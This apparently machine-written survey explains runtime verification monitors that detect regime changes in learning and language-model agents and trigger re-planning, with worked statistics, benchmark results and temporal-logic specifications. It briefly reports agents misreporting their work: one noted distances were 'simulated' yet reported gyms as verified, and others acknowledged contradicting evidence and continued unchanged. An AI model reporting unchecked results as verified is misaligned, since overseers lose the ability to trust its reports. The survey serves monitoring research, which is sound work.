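# Runtime verification monitors that detect regime changes and trigger re-planning in learning agents

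## What a monitor over a learning agent does

Runtime verification means checking a program while it runs by comparing the record of what it has done with a written requirement. The program that makes the comparison is called a monitor. The term "runtime verification" dates from a 2001 workshop on problems that lay between formal proof and testing.

A learning agent is software that chooses its actions based on what it has learned about its surroundings. That knowledge can become outdated when, for example, a web service changes its interface, a robot's gripper wears down, or customers start to behave differently, and usually nobody tells the agent. A monitor can compare what the agent expected with what happened and, when the two no longer match, raise an alarm that makes the agent revise its model of the world, its plan, or both.

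An agent might rely on a tool, such as a service that looks up customer records, and have learned from experience that 90% of calls succeed. The success rate then falls to 60% without warning. The chance of completing a plan that needs five successful calls in a row drops from 59% to about 8%, and any alternative to the tool that works more than 60% of the time is now the better choice. But each failure looks the same as the failures the agent has always seen in one call out of ten.

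### The agent, the trace and the alarm

The usual terms for describing an agent's situation come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward is a number that scores the result, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In the example, the state includes which records the agent still lacks, calling the tool is an action, and 0.9 is the transition probability from "record missing" to "record found".

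*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes a changing environment as a series of such set-ups. The transition probabilities are P₀ until step T₀, then P₁ until step T₁, and so on, and the rewards may switch in the same way. Each of these periods is a regime, and a switch from one to the next is a regime change.

An agent that plans needs a model to predict where its actions will lead. The model may consist of equations, learned probabilities, planning rules or a hypothesis stated in words. The agent observes the state, updates the model, uses it to compute a plan, acts, and observes again. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as a reasoning engine that selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions, and defines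 the plan as the sequence of actions to which the agent commits. Such an agent's assumptions about the world are often unwritten, and someone has to write them down before a monitor can check them.

The monitor sits outside this loop. It reads the trace, the time-ordered record of observations, actions and outcomes, and issues verdicts. An alarm is a verdict that calls for a response, such as gathering more evidence or re-planning. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) built these parts as separate software components in a system called AgenticRV. Its adapters turn tool calls, messages and state updates into events, each monitor receives only the fields it needs, and a decision component combines the verdicts and selects a reaction.

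AgenticRV can block an operation only at points where the software holds the operation back until the verdict arrives. Elsewhere a monitor only observes, and anything it triggers happens after the operation has run. That is often good enough for regime changes, since the evidence consists of the outcomes of completed calls. A more serious limit, which Ferrando proves, is that no monitor can always be right if two traces look identical to it but require different verdicts. A log that lists the agent's calls but omits whether they succeeded is therefore useless for the running example, however good the statistics. The record of success should also come from the tool's own response, because a language model's statement that a call worked is not evidence that it did. Ferrando makes the same point about a model's statement that an action has approval.

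*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a complete loop of monitoring and re-planning in robot manipulation. The agent starts with a physics simulator that lacks some mechanism, such as glue. It writes code for the missing mechanism, plans with the extended simulator, and attaches an expected outcome to each step of the plan, for instance that two glued blocks will rise together. If only one block rises, the remaining steps are cancelled by default. The agent can then change the plan, run an experiment, re-estimate a quantity such as the glue's curing time, or rewrite the program. It solved every evaluated run in five simulated domains, with fewer steps in the environment than the competing systems. However, the agent writes its own expectations and, if mistaken, may never write the check that would expose its mistake, which is a reason to keep the monitor separate from the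 agent.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that work through a computer's command line. The study took tasks that an agent had already solved and broke an assumption behind the solution while keeping the task solvable. For example, a directory the agent expected to write to might become read-only. On one set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. With the change described in the instructions, the models recovered 71.7% of the loss on average. This is encouraging for monitors, but the instructions specified the exact change, while an alarm may indicate only that something has changed.

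### One run instead of all runs

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines the field as techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Model checking and theorem proving cover every execution, the first by using a program to examine all the executions that a model of the system allows, and the second by mathematical argument. (Here the model describes the software being checked, whereas an agent's model describes the world it acts on.) Their conclusions often hold only for the model, and the number of states can become too large to examine. A monitor checks the real system and doesn't need a description of its internals, but a run without violations doesn't rule out a violation in another run or at the next step.

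Testing, like monitoring, examines single executions. A tester typically chooses the inputs in advance and compares each output with the predicted one. A monitor takes whatever inputs arrive and can keep running after release, which is why Leucker and Schallhart liken monitoring to "testing forever".

Proof and testing both work less well on learned components. A proof often rests on assumptions about an environment that nobody can describe precisely, and Leucker and Schallhart recommend checking those assumptions at run time, above all in systems that adapt. Ferrando (2025) similarly argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that verifying language models before deployment is impractical because their internal reasoning is opaque, their outputs vary and their developers keep updating them, but that a monitor can still check their visible behavior. Regime changes strengthen the case for monitoring,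 because a test in March may correctly find that a tool succeeds 90% of the time, and that result may no longer apply in April.

The practical evidence for monitoring is weaker than the argument for it. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing safety on language-model agents. They cite a household-agent study in which it cut unsafe actions by 65%. However, its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, and the review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating. Monitoring for outdated assumptions is rarer. *SoK* (2026), a study of the reusable skills that language-model agents use, describes how changes in tools, interfaces or data formats can break an unchanged skill, and finds that most current systems do not detect such drift proactively.

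### Broken rules, unusual inputs and outdated models

Engineers use monitors to answer three easily confused questions: whether the agent broke a rule, whether an input is unusual, and whether the agent's model still predicts what happens.

The running example shows how these monitors differ. Suppose the agent has permission to call the record service and stays within its quota. The requests concern ordinary customers, and the agent has seen the error messages before. A rule monitor detects no violation, and an input monitor detects nothing unusual. A monitor that compares outcomes with the expected 90% success rate detects that four calls in ten now fail. If a customer had instead written in a language new to the agent, the input monitor would have raised an alarm even though the tool still worked as predicted.

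In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) make a similar division for a vision system that finds the runway during landing. They distinguish monitors of operating conditions, of inputs that differ from the training data, and of signs that the vision model itself is failing. They point out that a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Their monitors of model failure check single images for errors. A regime change shows up only over a series of predictions, and many of those may still be correct, as when the tool still works six times in ten after the fall.

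Research on data streams makes the same distinction in terms of probabilities. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the inputs P(X), from real drift, a change in the relation P(y | X) between the inputs and the value to be predicted. A weather model trained on autumn data encounters virtual drift in winter, provided the same readings still mean the same weather. A new strain of an illness brings real drift, because the same symptoms now point to a different disease. A monitor can detect virtual drift from the inputs alone, but it typically needs the true answers to detect real drift (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*). A tool call often returns the true answer, but for a forecast of next year's sales, the monitor would have to wait a year.

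Enforcing rules does not repair an outdated plan either. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. The agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Rule monitors and input monitors can run alongside a monitor of the agent's model, but re-planning after a regime change depends on the model monitor.

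### Change and noise

Non-stationarity is any change over time in the process that generates the agent's data. In an abrupt change, the new regime replaces the old one from one step to the next, as when the tool's operator installs a faulty version overnight. Gradual drift is spread over multiple steps. The old and new regimes may mix for a while, with a growing share of calls going to a faulty server, or the success rate itself may slide from 90% to 89% and lower with no clear boundary. Khan and Sadaoui use "gradual" only for the mixture and call the slide "incremental".

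Regimes can also recur, as holiday shopping does every year, and this affects what an agent should keep. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that learn from the interaction history in their input without changing their internal parameters. After a change, old evidence in that history can mislead such an agent, but it can become useful again when the old regime returns. An agent that deletes its 90% estimate at the first alarm will have to relearn it once the operator has fixed the fault.

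Noise is variation within a regime. At a success rate of 90%, any two successive calls will both fail one time in a hundred, so two failures in a row don't show that the regime has changed. Khan and Sadaoui count a new pattern as drift only if it remains stable for some time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) applies a version of this idea to an agent whose world model consists of rules. The agent resumes learning only after its predictions fail repeatedly, for instance on more than n consecutive visits to the same state.

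Some designers skip detection and use what Khan and Sadaoui call passive methods, which update the model with every new observation on the assumption that change may be happening at any time. These methods suit slow drift but use more computing time. They can also lag badly if they give old data full weight. For example, an agent that has seen 900 successes in 1,000 calls and averages over its whole history will still estimate the success rate at about 87% after 100 calls at the new rate.

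### False alarms and detection delay

A false alarm is one raised when no change has occurred. Detection delay is the number of steps between a change and the alarm it causes. With any given detector, reducing false alarms tends to increase the delay, and vice versa, because it takes time to collect enough data to tell a change from a run of bad luck. A better detector can reduce both.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm after k failed calls in a row. If each call fails independently with probability q, the average wait for an alarm is (1 − qᵏ) / (qᵏ(1 − q)) calls. In this example, the regime change raises q from 0.1 to 0.4.

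| Failures in a row that trigger the alarm | Average calls until a false alarm | Average calls from the change to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 24 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 63 |

Requiring one more failure before raising an alarm makes false alarms about ten times rarer but makes the delay two to three times longer. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same trade-off with a detector that accumulates evidence until the total passes a threshold. In the paper's simulated data, the average shifts from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, which is too small a change to see by eye against random variation with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 steps after the change, but lowering the threshold to 1 led to a false alarm at step 112. Which error matters more depends on its consequences. A false alarm may waste a round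 of re-planning, while a late one leaves the agent acting on an outdated figure.

### The tasks in order

An engineer who wants a monitor for the record service has six things to do.

1. State the expectation in a form that a program can check. "The tool is reliable" will not do; "each call succeeds with probability 0.9" will. For expectations about order in time, such as a login before every call, there is temporal logic, a formal notation for statements of that sort.
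2. Choose a detector. Counting failures in a row is simple but throws away much of the evidence, because a single success resets the count.
3. Set the detector's threshold according to what false alarms and delays cost.
4. Probe, that is, take some actions purely to find out whether anything has changed. An agent that has given up on the tool produces no more outcomes, so a later repair would leave no mark on the trace. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with the extreme case of a dormant change, in which the agent's normal behaviour generates exactly the same data as before and only targeted interventions can reveal the difference.
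5. Respond to the alarm: re-estimate the success rate, then decide whether to add retries, switch to another tool or abandon the plan.
6. Test the whole arrangement on changes whose timing and size the tester controls, and also on long runs in which nothing changes.

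## Why agents keep acting on outdated hypotheses

Premature commitment means settling on a hypothesis or plan and continuing to act on it without the checks that would show it to be wrong or outdated. Bad reasoning can cause this, but even an agent that draws the right conclusion from every observation can take a long time to give up a hypothesis that used to be true, because it still gives weight to evidence from the old regime. Many language-model agents also stop looking for new evidence once they have a plan, and some notice the change but carry on as before.

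### How old evidence delays a change of mind

Suppose the agent weighs two hypotheses about the record service, "its success rate is always 90%" and "its success rate is always 60%". A Bayesian learner starts with some odds in favour of "always 90%". After each call, it multiplies those odds by the probability of the result under "always 90%" divided by its probability under "always 60%". A success therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a failure divides them by 0.4/0.1 = 4. In terms of log-odds, each success adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and each failure subtracts ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

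While the true rate is 90%, the log-odds grow on average by 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 ≈ 0.226 per call. Once the true rate is 60%, they fall by 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 ≈ 0.311 per call. Both figures are Kullback-Leibler divergences. For two probability distributions P and Q over outcomes x, the definition is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

This is the average evidence per observation in favour of P over Q when the data come from P. It is zero only if P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q usually changes the value, which is why the two figures differ.

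An agent that has made n calls at the old rate therefore needs, on average, about n × 0.226/0.311 ≈ 0.73n calls at the new rate to cancel them. That is about 73 calls after a history of 100, with a standard deviation of about 30 calls across runs, and about 727 after a history of 1,000. The delay has no upper limit because it grows with the number of calls the agent made while the tool worked well.

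If a second service is available that succeeds 75% of the time, an agent that began with even odds will still rate the record service higher until the log-odds return to zero. With 1,000 old calls in its history, the agent will stay with the worse service for about 727 calls and have about 109 avoidable failures. A crude rule that raises an alarm after three failures in a row takes 24 calls on average to do so, however long the history.

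The learner calculates correctly, but both of its hypotheses assume that the rate never changes, so a call made last year counts as much as one made today. CUSUM avoids this problem by keeping a running total that cannot fall below zero, which prevents a long good period from offsetting later evidence of a change. Prior probabilities that allow for a change also avoid it. The later section on detection methods covers both approaches.

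### Missing hypotheses and missing data

An agent that lacks the true hypothesis may never abandon an outdated one, however much evidence it sees. Suppose the only alternative to "always 0.9" is "the service is broken and succeeds 20% of the time", and the true success rate is 60%. Each success adds ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.504 to the log-odds of "always 0.9", and each failure subtracts ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.079. On average, the log-odds change by 0.6 × 1.504 − 0.4 × 2.079 ≈ +0.071 per call, so the agent becomes steadily more certain that 90% of calls succeed even though 40% fail.

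More data will not help, because a Bayesian learner settles on whichever of its hypotheses diverges least from the truth. Here the divergence is 0.311 for "always 0.9" and 0.382 for "always 0.2", so the learner settles on "always 0.9". Both hypotheses are poor descriptions, but the log-odds between them don't show this.

A monitor can avoid this problem by testing the current hypothesis without comparing it to alternatives. The hypothesis "always 0.9" implies about 10 failures in 100 calls, with a standard deviation of 3. Forty failures would be ten standard deviations above that, so the monitor can raise an alarm without an estimate of the new rate. The agent then needs a new hypothesis, and the blicket-detector experiment described later tests one way of getting it.

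In the self-sealing case, the agent's hypothesis keeps it from collecting the data that would refute it. Suppose the agent has moved to the 75% service, and the operator then repairs the record service. The agent no longer calls the record service, so "always 0.9" and "always 0.6" predict the same observations. The divergence between them is zero, the log-odds do not change, and the delay is infinite. This is a dormant change, which only a probe can reveal. In a milder version, the agent keeps making calls but explains failures away. If it blames each failed call on a misspelt customer name and leaves that call out of its count, the failures do not count against the hypothesis.

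### Looking once and not again

Language-model agents often gather information at the start of a task and then rely on it without checking for changes. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models planning tasks in simulated versions of six real cities. Of these tasks, 149 had both a fixed and a changing version, with the same starting conditions and request. In one example, the agent has to arrange a group dinner, and in the changing version the obvious restaurant becomes unavailable while another extends its opening hours. The agent can look up traffic, weather and the status of places at any time, and it decides when to advance the simulated clock.

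Average success was 19.1% in the fixed world, 5.7% when only things relevant to the task changed, and 4.0% when unrelated things changed as well. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.5, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and an experimental version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Scores in the fixed world poorly predicted scores in the changing one. With only relevant changes, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 22.8% to 2.7%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped only from 26.2% to 14.1%. The tasks are hard even when nothing changes, and 2.7% is four of the 149 tasks, so small differences between the weaker scores mean little.

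The researchers had a language model assign each failed run in the changing worlds to one main cause, and failure to monitor for change accounted for 79.4% of the attributed failures. The agents' query logs are consistent with this, with between 72% and 95% of a model's queries falling in the first third of the simulated time. Only about a fifth of runs looked up an affected item after a relevant change, and about a third of the runs that had looked it up before the change never did so again. On average, runs observed fewer than 30% of the relevant changes, whether they made few queries or many.

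Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, saw a similar pattern in a grid game whose conditions shift every 25 steps. The four models stronger than Qwen3 (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) did nearly all their scanning and measuring in the earliest steps. Sensing uses energy in this game, so some restraint makes sense. But some agents kept their first ideas about the hidden rules even though the game's log included notices of the shifts.

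Newer models do better but still have this problem. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent handles a series of cases, in healthcare or finance for instance, and a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best in each. To learn the rule, the agent can also invent cases and try them out. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. A different factor replaces one of those in the rule, and the effect of a second factor reverses.

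On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, the six models that had learned anything lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. At the end, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, the agent described the same rule before and after the change. GPT-6 Luna did so in 65.6% of its episodes. After the change, it repeated fewer than one of its earlier trials on average, and an agent that never repeats an earlier trial can't see whether its result has changed.

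When the researchers required trials before every batch, the average number of trials rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by about 2 points. Giving the agents more evidence without their asking for it raised scores by 9.4 points on average. Agents probably choose uninformative trials, although the study did not measure trial quality directly. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the size of the gap may have changed again.

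### Seeing the change and carrying on

An agent can receive evidence against its hypothesis and still not act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures through run records. In 68 runs, 72% of those analysed, the record contained evidence that contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. For example, one agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

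The agent did respond in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent repeated the same loop in a different form. A monitor that triggers re-planning without changing the agent's model will probably produce the same result.

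Even a newly formed belief can resist correction. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing household tasks in a text simulator, where an agent may see a knife on the table and keep searching for one. They collected 100 such cases from trained agents. At three moments in each case, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and compared its leaning towards "yes" and "no" to tell what it believed. Before the action, the models leaned neither way. After the action, but before seeing its result, they leaned strongly towards a wrong answer. The result shifted them slightly, but they still favoured the wrong answer.

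The researchers call this belief inertia. It differs from the Bayesian delay because the mistaken belief was only one step old and had no large body of earlier evidence behind it. When they added a description of the true state to the input, the models' leanings became correct and their success rate rose markedly.

Estimate-Verify-Update, a proposed remedy, makes the agent write down what it expected its last action to do, whether the observation matches, and a revised summary of the world before each new action. Prompting DeepSeek V3.2 to do this, without training, raised its success rate by 3.28 percentage points on average. Training two small Qwen models to do it added 10.37 points. On one benchmark, the method scored 49.8%, compared with 46.3% for an agent that simply reflected several times, and it used fewer words of reasoning.

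Like Estimate-Verify-Update, a separate monitor compares expectations with outcomes, but it has the advantage that it can store the prediction before the agent acts. In Estimate-Verify-Update, the model writes down what it expected when the observation is already in its input, so nothing stops the estimate from drifting towards the result. The method also has trouble with noisy or sparse feedback, such as that from the record service, which routinely fails one time in ten.

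Noticing a change and revising a strategy seem to be separate abilities. In Singh and colleagues' command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 recognised the changed condition in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed.

### How much a perfect monitor could recover

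Two experiments allow a rough estimate of how much an agent gains from knowing about every change. Zhou and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with all the relevant updates. Average success rose from 7.2% to 16.3%, compared with 21.9% for the same models in the fixed world. Full information restored 9.1 of the 14.7 points lost to change, or 62%. In the command-line study, the average recovery was 71.7%, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. A monitor that caught every change immediately and never raised a false alarm might therefore recover three-fifths to three-quarters of what these agents lose.

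In both experiments, the agents were told what had changed. An alarm that signals only that something has changed would probably help less, because the agent would have to find out what changed, and the evidence on how agents search is discouraging. The command-line agents were also told before their first action, when they had no plan to abandon.

The remaining loss comes from how agents respond to the changes they observe. Among runs that had only relevant changes, 14.1% observed all of them. Of those, 43.1% ended in a correct decision, while in 36.4% the agent reported every change correctly and still decided wrongly. The 79.4% figure for monitoring failures hides this problem because each failed run was assigned one main cause, and an agent that misses a change can't go on to mishandle it. Still, the estimate assumes that the agent can ignore the monitor's alarm. A monitor that forces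 the agent to re-estimate the success rate and plan again could do better than one that only informs it.

### When the reliable tool changes

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes an experiment close to the running example. An agent schedules meetings with three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which works at a time. Calls to the other groups return a failure with no explanation. Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B takes over without notice. After turn 40, the session splits into three copies with the same history. In one, A works again; in another, C works for the first time; in the third, B keeps working. The third copy is a no-shift control, which shows how the agent would have behaved had nothing changed. After turn 65, the two copies in which the working group changed each split again in the same way.

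The test measures target share, the fraction of the agent's calls that go to the working group of tools. It also measures task completion, the fraction of turns in which the agent completes the task, even if it also calls tools that fail. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies the target shares from successive periods, so one bad period lowers the whole score.

GPT-5.5's target share was 52% both after the return to A and in the control, where B kept working, so the figure reflects its habit of calling several groups at once rather than rigidity. When C took over, its target share fell to 25%, but it still completed 87% of turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's set-shifting accuracy was 0.82 in the control, but only 0.41 after the return to A and 0.38 after the move to C. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite completed only 39% of turns once C was the working group.

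GPT-5.5's habit is wasteful, and in a live system it would add delay and use up quotas. But it also protects the agent from the self-sealing trap, because it keeps producing fresh outcomes for every group. A designer who trains an agent to make only the calls it needs may remove that protection without noticing, and would have to replace it with deliberate probes.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's went from 0.38 to 0.74, but Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite improved only from 0.25 to 0.32 and Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 barely moved, from 0.13 to 0.15. After a move to C, mimo missed the working group more often with the instruction than without it. Four models, with eight runs each under the new instruction, are too few to show which agents will respond to such advice.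 The instruction also suits settings where a working tool never fails. An agent that followed it with the record service would abandon a working tool on every tenth call.

Reversal learning, a standard task from psychology, adds the missing randomness. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 choose 250 times between two planets. In most periods one planet gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%; in some, both did so half the time. The instructions included a warning that the better planet might change several times. When the periods came in random order, DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed with the formerly better planet for 27.4 choices on average after a change, Gemini-3-Flash for 10.1 and GPT-5.2 for 10.9. Human players in the comparison data stayed for 2.9.

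The models also switched less often than people after a loss. DeepSeek-V3.2 switched 4% of the time and the other two 21%, compared with about 50% for people. This is weak evidence on its own, because the better planet loses one time in five and a sensible player often ignores a single loss. The long runs on the wrong planet are stronger evidence. So is a learning model that the researchers fitted to the choices, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 learned roughly five to sixteen times faster from wins than from losses. When one planet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, a loss is as informative as a win, and in the record-service example a failure should count more than three times as much as a success.

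The rigidity did not show in total scores. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 136.1 wins in 250 choices, almost level with the human average of 137.4. A test for outdated hypotheses therefore has to measure an agent's behaviour just after a change. All three models, like those in Ye's experiment, now have successors.

### Changing one's mind on noise

A learner with little history makes the opposite mistake. If it starts with even odds between "always 0.9" and "always 0.6", a single failure makes the second hypothesis four times as likely as the first, and it takes four successes to reverse the order. But a healthy record service fails about one call in ten. An agent that forgets quickly so that it can react quickly always has this problem, so it abandons good tools and re-plans unnecessarily.

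*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures both mistakes with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. A model receives a list of possible rules for number sequences, or of possible faults in an electrical circuit. As evidence arrives, it must identify which candidates remain possible, and a program checks the answer at every turn. In one kind of test, the new evidence is redundant and the answer should stay the same. In another, a correction replaces an earlier item and the answer should change. In a third, the researchers add an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority, that should not affect the answer.

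The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, before and after the researchers trained it with rewards for keeping the correct list. A case counts as a failure if the model goes wrong in any of three attempts, which makes the rates look high.

| Mistake | Number rules, before and after training | Circuit faults, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer after redundant evidence | 47.0% → 6.0% | 43.2% → 12.1% |
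| Wrong answer after a correction | 60.0% → 8.0% | 62.7% → 15.9% |
| Correct answer lost after an irrelevant remark | 83.7% → 18.6% | 95.4% → 16.3% |

Across both models and both tasks, training cut failures by 70.9% on average. Careful instructions helped much less, and in the number task they raised Qwen3.5-9B's post-correction failure rate from 60% to 69%. In a pilot study of 135 number-rule cases with irrelevant remarks, the larger models GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates of 20.0% to 46.7%.

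The irrelevant remarks that invoked authority did the most damage. A monitor's message is likely to look authoritative to the agent, so a false alarm could make the agent abandon a correct belief. An alarm that includes the evidence, such as "14 of the last 40 calls failed; 4 expected", is safer than one that only reports that the tool has become unreliable.

Even a justified revision can go too far. *AGM-Bench* tested seven models on 2,400 invented reasoning problems, using a formal theory of how a rational agent should revise its beliefs. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions. But over repeated revisions, they kept information that the problem had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained for reasoning, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better but deteriorated faster over successive revisions.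 When the record service's success rate falls, an agent with this weakness might also discard what it had correctly learned about logins and quotas.

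## Writing the agent's expectations as checkable specifications

A specification states in advance which observations count against an agent's expectation, so the agent can't later reinterpret them as consistent with it. "After a request, a confirmation arrives within five steps" is clear enough for a person, but a specification that a program can check must also state when the five steps begin and whether one confirmation can count for two requests.

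### From a sentence to a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements. It treats a trace as a sequence of steps, and a basic statement such as "request" is either true or false at each step. The main operators are:

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step until then.

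With a time limit added to F, the confirmation rule becomes

G (request → F[1,5] confirm).

Plain LTL has no time limits, but nested X operators give the same result:

G (request → X(confirm ∨ X(confirm ∨ X(confirm ∨ X(confirm ∨ X confirm))))).

The formula doesn't pair confirmations with particular requests, so one confirmation counts for every request from the previous five steps. If each request needs its own confirmation, the engineer has to add identifiers and use a first-order temporal logic, which allows rules of the form "for every request r".

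In past-time LTL, Y φ means that φ held at the previous step, and O φ means that φ has held at least once so far. The confirmation rule becomes Y⁵ request → O[0,4] confirm, which requires at every step that if a request occurred five steps ago, a confirmation has come since. A monitor can evaluate this immediately because it depends only on events that have already happened.

Ferrando uses past-time rules for an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may apply a fix only if someone approved it within the last six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. The limits count only the events that reach the monitor, so an engineer who filters out diagnostic events to save computing time can make an old approval look recent.

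### An automaton for the confirmation rule

Software can translate an LTL formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads events. Seven states are enough for the confirmation rule: "idle", five waiting states that count the steps left, and "violated".

A request moves the automaton from "idle" to "5 left". While it waits, a confirmation returns it to "idle", and any other event reduces the count by one. If only one step is left and the next event is not a confirmation, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there. A second request during the wait does not restart the count, because the first deadline comes sooner.

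| Step | Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 5 left | inconclusive |
| 2 | other | 4 left | inconclusive |
| 3 | confirmation | idle | inconclusive |
| 4 | request | 5 left | inconclusive |
| 5 | other | 4 left | inconclusive |
| 6 | other | 3 left | inconclusive |
| 7 | other | 2 left | inconclusive |
| 8 | other | 1 left | inconclusive |
| 9 | other | violated | false |

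The verdicts follow the definition in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011). A verdict is false if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. At step 3 the agent has its confirmation, but the verdict is still inconclusive because a later request may go unanswered.

The confirmation rule can never become permanently true, but other rules can. For example, "no lookup before login" (¬lookup U login) becomes permanently true if the agent logs in before making any lookup, and the monitor can then stop checking it. If a lookup comes first, the rule is false. A monitor with only two verdicts could not distinguish a requirement the agent has met from one it may still break.

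Bauer and colleagues show how to build the smallest deterministic automaton that reports whether a formula is true or false as soon as the answer is certain. On a collection of real specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions. *LTL3 Tools*, a set of programs based on this work, generates such monitors.

### Expectations that no finite trace can settle

Without its deadline, the confirmation rule becomes G (request → F confirm), which means every request eventually gets a confirmation. After any finite trace, a missing confirmation may still arrive, so the monitor can't report a violation. A later request may also go unanswered, so the monitor can't report that the rule is satisfied either, and it would report "inconclusive" forever.

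Bauer and colleagues adopt Pnueli and Zaks's definition, under which a property is monitorable after a given trace if the monitor could still reach a verdict of true or false. The rule without a deadline fails this test from the first step. An agent's belief that a failing tool "will recover eventually" passes, because a recovery would confirm it, though no number of failures could refute it. If the belief is instead that "the tool will recover within 50 calls", 50 failed calls in a row would refute it.

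Another solution is possible when a session has a definite end. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which lists a language-model agent's unmet obligations when its session ends and asks the agent to meet them. Any that remain unmet count as violations. This works for a missing confirmation, but an alarm about an outdated model would come too late to help if it were raised only at the end of the session.

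### Margins, counts and averages

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities and can return a number as well as a verdict. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a simulated cart that moves left and right to balance a pole. For 20 steps, the pole must tilt less than 12 degrees and the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the centre:

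G[0,19] (|tilt| < 12 ∧ |position| < 2.4).

The robustness value measures the margin by which a requirement holds. The condition |tilt| < 12 has the value 12 − |tilt|. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the values they cover, "eventually" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose the pole must always tilt less than 12 degrees and the cart must always stay less than 2.4 units from the centre. If the largest tilt is 9 degrees and the cart's largest distance from the centre is 2.1 units, the robustness is min(12 − 9, 2.4 − 2.1) = 0.3. A positive value means that the requirement holds, and a shrinking one can warn of a violation before it happens. Because this minimum compares degrees with distances, a designer should first put both on a common scale.

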